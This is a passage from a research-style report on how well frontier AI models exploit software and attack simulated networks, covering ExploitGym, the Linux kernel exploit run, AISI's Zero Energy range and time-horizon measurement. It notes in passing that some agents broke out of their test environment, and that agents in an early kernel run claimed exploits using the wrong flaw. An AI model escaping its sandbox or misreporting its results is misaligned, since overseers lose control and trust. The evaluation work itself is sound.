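ExploitGym is much larger and covers more kinds of software. The first version had 898 tasks: 520 used ordinary programs, 185 V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally doesn't see the patch. It must recover a hidden string that only code with forbidden privileges can reach. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the first one used the assigned flaw. When Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

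In the first tests, each agent had one two-hour attempt at each task, with standard defences off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The models differed most on kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12 and no other model solved more than one. The researchers then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks that agents had solved. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, so the defences stopped most of these exploits.

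Given up to six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well after two hours, while the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour, at about 15 exploits.

For Astra, OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks that keeps the test environment offline, partly to make it harder for an agent to break out of the test, as OpenAI's own agents had done earlier in the year. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks, or about 368, and Sol solved 30.3%. Both had a token limit but no time limit. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from May because the tasks and limits had changed. OpenAI has since claimed a 51% relative improvement for GPT-6 Cyber over GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. The number of tasks the model solved can't be worked out from that relative figure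 alone.

### Why only one benchmark is full

Astra's perfect score means ExploitBench can't measure further progress, while more than half of ExploitGym remains unsolved. ExploitBench is harder in one respect, because it keeps V8's defences on, but its tasks give the agent more help. The patch shows which lines are faulty and often includes a test that triggers the flaw. ExploitBench also covers only one program, and a model can earn full marks from its best attempt out of five, even if that attempt uses a different flaw, as happened with Astra.

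ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress and rejects an exploit that uses the wrong flaw. Many of the software flaws in its tasks came from fuzzing, which finds crashes whether or not an attacker could use them. Some may be impossible to exploit, and the researchers don't have a working exploit for every task to rule this out. The highest possible score is therefore probably below 100%, but nobody knows how far below. If a future model's score levels off at 60%, the model might have reached the limit of the benchmark rather than of its own ability.

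### Recent flaws in V8

To reduce the effect of memorisation, OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. The agent has to run its own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

That sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference between the models. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its launch post that the 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's 39% is still more than three times as high. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the scores are presumably averages over several attempts rather than counts of flaws.

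Astra's score may have fallen from 100% to 39.0% because it could rely less on memorisation, but the new test is also harder in other ways. It counts only code execution, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow it. Memory also can't explain everything Astra did on the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

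More evidence of this kind comes from Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's internal set of 22 targets. All but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days, and 14 of the targets are programs that read files, like the image library. Astra broke into 10 of the 22, including five of the file readers, and Sol broke into one.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, on models without the safeguards in the public versions. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits. The closest outside comparison is FrontierCyber, which Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI.

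| Test | Who ran it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym, revised version | OpenAI | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | OpenAI | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |

### A hardened browser and operating system

OpenAI also tested Astra on two complete, well-defended products in a laboratory. The company hasn't named the products because some of the flaws may remain unpatched. OpenAI's security experts monitored the model for safety and checked its results, but they couldn't give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

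In the browser, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to run commands on the computer. Astra took 29 hours to build this exploit. The experts then discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra took up to 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control of the machine.

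Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. Astra did exploit a common browser's JavaScript engine in that test, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape.

Both findings can be true, because Irregular's agents had no internet access and may have had different targets. OpenAI's experiment shows that Astra can sometimes break a hardened product with enough time and support. It doesn't show how often, because OpenAI describes one success against each product and gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

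### Exploits for the Linux kernel

The largest reported set of AI-built exploits came from a run on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. ITPro identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided the work among groups of agents. The first group identified the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724.

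Agents next tried to turn the most promising flaws into exploits on machines with the standard protections of a desktop Linux system. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Some exploits used the same flaw, so there were 948 distinct flaws. The whole run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. An earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had developed 24 such exploits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. To compare the models fairly, we would need to know that they had similar budgets.

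The number is far higher than the kernel results in ExploitGym would lead one to expect, partly because the agents could choose which flaws to exploit. ExploitGym assigns a flaw and counts a failure if the agent can't exploit it. In the Linux run, the agents could collect thousands of candidates and concentrate on the best ones. A real attacker can also choose this way, and needs only one exploit that works. But all 948 exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine or some other way of running programs there, so none would be enough to break in from outside.

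In an early run, the agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the assigned one. Those 20 exploits did gain root access, but fixing the assigned flaw would not have stopped them. OpenAI added a separate check for this, and its researchers review every exploit and patch before sending it to the maintainers. In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers also found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before. OpenAI has kept the details private, so other specialists can't yet judge how new the techniques are.

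It's not clear how many of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. By the end of the ten-day run and review, Linux developers had patched 61 of them and prepared patches for another 43, and 299 were being publicly reported or discussed. If these groups don't overlap, 545 flaws had no public fix or discussion. If the 299 include all the others, 649 did not. Neither number is a count of zero-days at the time of discovery, because some of the publicly discussed flaws may have been unknown when the agents found them, and other researchers may have already reported some of the rest privately.

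## Carrying out an intrusion over many steps

An attacker with one of the Linux kernel exploits would still need a way into a company's network and a route to the data they want. An intrusion can take dozens of steps, and an agent that is good at each one may still fail to complete them all.

In April 2025 the security-training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI and human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy, one-step challenges, doing about as well as the 403 human teams. The human teams did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps. The figures come from Hack The Box, which was launching a product for testing AI agents.

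### What a long task demands

Suppose an agent controls an ordinary employee's account at a company and has been told to copy the customer records, a task that will take hundreds of actions. It searches the network and finds a file server, a test website, some printers and a database it can't log in to.

The agent has to remember its goal while it works on other things. It could spend three hours exploiting an interesting flaw in the test website before discovering that the website connects to nothing else. An agent that remembered its goal was the customer records would first check what the website connects to.

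The agent also has to record what it learns. On the file server, it finds a password in an old script. The password doesn't open the database, so it looks useless. Hours later the agent reaches a backup server where the same password works, but it will only try the password if its notes include it and where it came from. A scaffold can provide a file for notes, but the model determines what to write there and when to look.

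Most leads on a network go nowhere, and it is hard to tell when to give up on one. A failed login may look the same whether the password is wrong, the account is locked or the server is briefly down. An agent that gives up at once will abandon good routes, but if it never gives up, it will use up its token budget on a bad one. Unlike a puzzle, which is designed to have a solution, a particular server may not lead anywhere.

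The agent will also make mistakes. Some are obvious, such as crashing the service it was using, but others are harder to notice. If the agent misreads a message and concludes that it controls the backup server, it may plan its next 20 actions around access it doesn't have. To recover, it has to notice that its results no longer make sense, work out which belief was wrong and go back.

### How errors add up

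Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in AISI's range "The Last Ones", and an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at another, the agent's chance of completing all 32 is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. With a 99% success rate at each step, the chance is about 72%, so a gain of four percentage points per step makes the agent nearly four times as likely to complete the intrusion.

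Retrying failed steps helps even more. If the agent can retry each failed step once, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time. It then finishes about 92% of its runs, more than the agent that succeeds at 99% of steps but cannot retry.

However, an agent retries a step only if it detects the failure. If it detects half of its failures, it succeeds at about 97.4% of steps and finishes about 43% of its runs.

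| Success per attempt | Second attempt | Runs that complete all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Never | 19% |
| 95% | After half of the failures | 43% |
| 95% | After every failure | 92% |
| 99% | Never | 72% |

Real steps are not independent or equally hard. An agent that always completes 31 of the steps, but succeeds at the other one only 19% of the time, also finishes 19% of its runs. A second attempt at the hard step raises that to only about 35%, assuming it has the same chance of success as the first. If the model lacks knowledge that the step requires, it may fail every time.

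Each step also affects later ones. A password found early on may give access to five machines and make the next ten steps trivial, while losing a note can make a simple step impossible. There may be several routes to the same database, so an agent that fails at one step can try another route. On a network that people are watching, a second attempt gives them another chance to notice the intruder.

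These effects work in different directions, so multiplying percentages can't predict how a model will do on a real network. But the calculation helps explain why models can start completing whole intrusions quite suddenly. A model that fails at 5% of steps and one that fails at 1% may look similar on short tasks, but they perform very differently on long ones.

### The Last Ones

On The Last Ones, where the agent starts inside the network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and completed all 32 in three of them. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, just over half of the 32.

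Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the model, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished six of ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of finished runs. With only ten runs for each model, though, the difference could also be due to chance.

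AISI concludes from the newer checkpoint that estimates of what the best models can do may change noticeably without a new model release. An evaluation done before a launch can therefore go out of date even if the product keeps its name.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. Security specialists call these computers operational technology, to distinguish them from ordinary office IT. An attacker often has to get through the office systems to reach the industrial ones.

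The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower. AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. It never reached the industrial systems, so the failure is little evidence of how it would have handled them. The same problem can affect any range in which the agent must complete the stages in order, because an agent that stops at the fifth step never attempts the twentieth. Evaluators could test the later steps by starting a few runs further in.

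The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs. By May 2026, one model had completed both of AISI's ranges, though neither range had anyone defending it.

### Zero Energy

The designers of AISI's early ranges deliberately included a route made up of weaknesses for an agent to find. For its next test, AISI tried to build a network that would keep attackers out. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes this as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route through a company network when nobody has planted one. Specialists had analysed the likely threats to the network and reviewed its design before the test.

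The range, called "Zero Energy", simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review found no complete route to the target. AISI therefore couldn't be sure in advance that the range could be solved.

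The network described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. It has three separate "forests" for the corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and administrators, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The machines also run endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity and tries to block it.

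The agent started on a separate machine connected to the network, with no login for any of the company's systems and no internet access. AISI gave it the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, with no hints. To prove it had succeeded, the agent had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed. An unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

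| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It had spent five months on the project, and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's concern that models may be able to solve future ranges before it finishes building them.

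AISI was also surprised by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They combined what they learned on different systems, drawing on cryptography and detailed knowledge of Windows and network protocols. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. One likely reason is that an agent could get through those ranges by recognising the weaknesses their designers had left. Zero Energy required research and persistence, and GPT-6 Astra typically kept going for almost two days.

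GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 runs, but it could still fail sometimes, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July.

### How far the result reaches

A misconfigured router gave the models an advantage that AISI hadn't intended. An agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the company, and so reach protected services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts) without first taking over an outward-facing machine. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

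Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about breaking into a well-run company from the internet. But the advantage didn't make the rest easy. The models had no logins, and Sol failed every time on the same range. AISI plans to isolate the network better and run the test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

AISI also missed the mistake in its own review, according to Diario TI. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so an attack that depends on such a mistake isn't unrealistic. But the network the models defeated was less secure than its designers thought.

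No security operations centre watched the network. The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, cut off machines or changed passwords. A good security team would have had many chances to do these things over a 15-hour run. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade such a team, or proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

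Some of the usual Windows protections were missing. AISI had turned off virtualization-based security, which uses the processor to isolate the most sensitive parts of Windows, because it didn't work well on simulated machines. This also disabled Credential Guard, which protects the login secrets stored on a machine. Attackers often use stolen logins to move through a network, so disabling it may have made the task easier. The machines also had no patches from September 2026 onwards, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many companies are further behind, but one that installs patches promptly would be better protected.

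The network was small, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems to exploit that accumulate in most companies. This probably made some things harder for the models. The NCSC thinks the network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Zero Energy had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on to manage logins and detect attacks, so the result doesn't show how the models would cope with them. The goal also didn't cover everything a criminal might want. After taking over the research systems, a thief would still have to find the valuable files and get them out.

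The test may also understate what the models can do. According to Help Net Security, better scaffolding, larger budgets and help from a person could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also says that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, so Sol's failures don't show that models of its generation can't do the task.

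A recovered password hash doesn't prove that an agent attacked the network as a real intruder would, because the agent might have got it through a fault in the test software. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such a fault is an unlikely explanation for the Astra models' results on Zero Energy, given AISI's account of the experiments and tools they used. The router mistake was part of the simulated company, so an attacker could fairly use it.

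Taken together, the evidence supports the claim that an Astra model with its safeguards off can move through a carefully secured Windows network on its own, if it can already reach the company's internal systems and nobody responds to the intrusion.

### Token budgets and the cost of an intrusion

GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, which cost an average of about $2.30 per million at OpenAI's public prices. An attacker using the public version would first have to get past its safeguards.

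The median also shows how much a token limit can affect a score. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used more than about 73 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped every run at that point, it would have recorded a success rate of roughly 50% instead of 100%. If the price per token was the same, the $50 run used about 22 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would therefore probably have produced no successes, and the model would have looked no better than Sol.

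On The Last Ones, AISI allowed recent models up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens, so its average of 22 steps depends partly on the limit. Comparisons across several generations are less reliable because AISI gave some older models far fewer runs at the full budget, and the oldest ones at most 10 million tokens.

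An attacker who can keep trying cares about the average cost of each success, which is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose a run costs $168 and succeeds three times in ten. A successful intrusion then takes 3.3 runs on average and costs $560. If the model succeeded every time, the cost would fall to $168, even with token prices unchanged. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded as often as GPT-6 Astra, but cut the median cost by about 60% and the median time by nearly two thirds.

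These sums don't include the cost of getting initial access, hiding the attack or using what the agent steals, and on a real network a failed run may alert the defenders. But $168 is so little that computing costs alone would hardly deter anyone from attacking a company with valuable data.

### Whether the results conflict

Results on other tests are less dramatic. On AgentCyberRange, a benchmark of separate attack tasks, GPT-5.5 working through Codex completed 16.1% of the web exploitation tasks, which involve breaking in through a website, and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks, which cover what an attacker does after getting in. GPT-5.5 is older than either version of Astra, so these scores don't contradict the Zero Energy results. But they do fit the concern about the starting position on Zero Energy, because if getting in is harder for models than moving around inside, a test that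 lets them skip the first part will make them look more capable than they are.

GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, so it could do the whole task on that one network, but not reliably. That success rate is close to its 31.7% score on the post-exploitation tasks, but that score covers many tasks and means that the model could do some of them and not others.

Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is harder to reconcile with Zero Energy because both organisations tested GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model could solve the group above these, the hardest. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the challenges Irregular rates as harder aren't necessarily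 harder for a model.

Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy but often failed on FrontierCyber, probably mainly because the targets differ. A company network contains many machines and services, so an attacker who fails against one can try another, and Astra needed only one combination that worked. A FrontierCyber challenge sets a specific objective on a particular system, which may have no flaw the model can exploit. The time and tokens available may also explain part of the difference, since Astra typically needed more than 40 hours on Zero Energy. Internet access can't explain it, because Astra had none in either test.

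The word "hardened" also covers a wide range of protection. AISI's network followed good practice in its design but lacked Credential Guard and recent patches. A fully hardened browser has every defence turned on, including the sandbox that Irregular turned off in its test. Both organisations can be right about Astra if it is good at finding gaps between well-protected systems but worse at breaking a single product with every defence in place.

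Astra did much better than Sol in all the tests, but the size of the improvement depends on how many targets a test has. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's test suites, the average success rate rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. On Zero Energy it rose from 0% to 100%. Every Zero Energy run had the same obstacles, so a model's success rate was either zero or close to 100%, depending on whether it could get past the hardest one. Repeating the test 12 times shows how reliable a model is on that network, but not how well it would do on others.

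Nobody has yet published a test of the Astra models on a large and varied set of company networks, which would be needed to estimate how many they could break into. According to Help Net Security, Haigh thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, and doesn't say how large the share might be.

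## Measuring growth by the length of task completed

The easiest way to track progress is to give each new model the same capture-the-flag tasks and compare the percentages solved. These percentages rose quickly in 2025. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a similar rise, from 40% to 80%, on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in real web applications.

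### How a benchmark fills up

Once a model scores 76%, later models can gain at most 24 points, however much better they are. Some points are also much harder to gain than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 "narrow" tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography, attacking a website or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. A model that solves only the two easiest groups scores 61%. Solving the third group as well raises its score to 89%, so the eight tasks in the hardest group are worth only 11 points. The same model would get a different score on a different mix of tasks.

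Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, says that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series count a task as solved if the model succeeds within 12 attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 93% of tasks. Peters cites a score of about 82%, with one attempt per task, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges. Comparing these two kinds of score doesn't show which company's model is better.

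AI models can already solve nearly all the tasks in some sets of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges in Irregular's Atomic suite at least once. Its average success rate was 100% on both vulnerability research and simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 85% and 94% respectively. The gap between the two models was far wider on FrontierCyber, where most challenges remain unsolved. Some short challenges are still difficult, though. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

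A saturated benchmark can still be useful for studying what people can do with AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which participants had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. Most of them, including people with some security background, could not solve the harder capture-the-flag tasks. By June 2026, RAND found that users without security expertise could solve all of these tasks with an AI agent. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

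### Turning task length into a measure

A time horizon measures progress in hours of human work instead of percentages. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and other researchers have adapted it to security. They first find or estimate how long each task takes a human expert. Then they run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The usual curve gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes an expert time t:

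p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the formula gives one half. The number k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers choose the values of h and k that best fit the model's results.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h / t)^k. If k is 1, doubling the task length halves the odds. The log of the odds is linear in the log of task length, so this is ordinary logistic regression on log task length.

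A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h / t)^k equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h80 = h / 4^(1/k)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours. If k is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If k is 2, its success rate is higher on tasks shorter than two hours and lower on longer ones, and its 80% horizon is one hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ in the length of task they complete reliably.

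If k is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. AISI's results from November 2025 fit this pattern, with a doubling time of eight months for both.

An agent's time horizon depends on how long a job would take a person, and the agent may be much faster or slower. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against the common mistake of treating the horizon as the length of time an agent can work unattended. For example, GPT-6 Astra typically worked for more than 40 hours on AISI's Zero Energy range, but that doesn't give it a 40-hour horizon.

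A horizon also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds on the same task. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It might solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the others, or it might have an even chance on each task. If every task gets one attempt, both cases produce the same curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that repeated runs can distinguish them. With two attempts per task, the first kind of model succeeds twice on 50% of the tasks and the second kind on 25%. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer the second kind, because it should eventually solve every task.

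For the same reason, a horizon curve can't confirm the simple calculation's assumption that an agent has a fixed chance of failing at each step of an intrusion. The risk might instead be highest at the start, while the agent is looking for a way in, or might grow as its notes get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives examples of different risk patterns that all produce the same horizon curve.

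### AISI's measurements

AISI calculates its cyber time horizons from its suite of narrow tasks, which had grown to 96 by mid-2026. It leaves out the cyber ranges because it had only two when it calculated these horizons. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take, and their estimates may be too high or too low.

AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task with a simple scaffold. Using the same limit for every model makes results from different years comparable, but it lowers the scores, particularly for newer models. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which means AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the suite.

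AISI estimates the rate of growth by taking the models that were the best of their time and fitting a curve in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the revised one.

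Only a few models were the best of their time, so a single unusual one could distort the trend. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster growth doesn't depend on any single release. But this check can't correct for problems that affect every model, such as wrong figures for how long the longest tasks take humans. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

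### From 16 minutes to 12 hours

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, so reaching 12 hours required a 45-fold increase, or about 5.5 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would have taken almost 26 months, until November 2027. At the earlier rate of eight months, it would have taken until about May 2029.

Yet by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Both models were well above the two earlier trends. AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether the results were a one-time jump or the start of faster growth.

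Comparing Sonnet 4.5 in September with Mythos Preview in May doesn't give a reliable doubling time for the horizon. Dividing those eight months by 5.5 doublings gives six weeks, but the calculation starts too low because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at cyber tasks when it came out. The 12-hour figure for Mythos Preview is also not a measured horizon, although the model solved every task up to that length.

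To measure an 80% horizon, AISI needs to see the model's success rate fall to 80% as tasks get longer. Mythos Preview's success rate never fell, even on the longest tasks, so its 80% horizon is longer than any task in the test, and the formula can't estimate it reliably. Suppose a model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks is 99%. Its 80% horizon would be about 297 hours if k is 1, but about 60 hours if k is 2. If the success rate were 97% instead, the horizons would be about 97 and 34 hours. A few dozen attempts can't distinguish 97% from 99%, and tasks that a model always solves give little information about k.

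If a model solves every task in the suite, the ordinary fit gives no finite horizon, because a longer horizon always fits the results slightly better. For this reason, *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without written reasoning, leaves out benchmarks on which a model scores 100%.

Six tasks are also too few to show that the horizon is at least 12 hours. If AISI had picked the six at random, a model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would still solve all six about one time in 20. Repeating the attempts doesn't help much, since a model that can solve a task once will often solve it again. The results on shorter tasks make such a low rate unlikely, but measuring Mythos Preview's horizon would require more long tasks, including some that it fails.

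### What the token limit changes

AISI says it can't calculate a horizon without a token limit because success rates are too high. The limit makes models fail some tasks they could otherwise solve, so AISI can calculate a horizon, but that horizon is less relevant to an attacker with a larger budget.

To see which tasks the token limit cuts off, AISI compared how long each task took a person with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. On average, a task that took a person twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens starts to cut off attempts at tasks that take an expert about an hour.

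*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of inference compute on performance in 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, each had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agent found out whether each submitted answer was correct and could continue if it was wrong. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to show their full ability.

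McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models could reach more tasks, and they solved those tasks more consistently and with fewer tokens. The gains in reach and consistency were largest on the harder tasks. A test with a small budget misses much of this progress because it ends before the models have made full use of their attempts.

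In a newer estimate from mid-2026, AISI put the 80% horizon of the best models at about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the horizon had also grown about 60% faster at the larger budget. If the doubling time at the smaller budget were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. The token limit therefore affects the growth rate as well as the horizon, so a doubling time means little without the token budget.

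Giving models 20 times as many tokens increased the horizon only sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, it should have grown at least 20-fold. Models probably fail some long tasks because they lack the necessary skill, though the measured growth may also be too low because there are few very long tasks to test them on.

The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task AISI had reported in May, so it probably comes from extending the curve beyond the data. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and so gives a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly every task, but the result then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The penalty may also help explain why AISI estimates a horizon of only two hours for the best models with 2.5 million tokens, even though Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more within that limit. The two-hour figure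 may also come from a trend line fitted to several models, which would put it below the newest model's own horizon.

AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of cyber time horizons by late November 2026. The Astra models therefore have no published AISI horizon.

### Lyptus Research

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) began an independent series of measurements. It applied METR's method to five security benchmarks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that this horizon had been doubling about every five months. The study was small, with one attempt per model at each task. Many of the human times were AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles.

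Peters then helped to set up Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, to repeat the study with better data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the new study took tasks from seven benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. It has estimates of how long 291 tasks take humans, which ten security professionals helped to calibrate. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, but every 5.7 months across those released since 2024.

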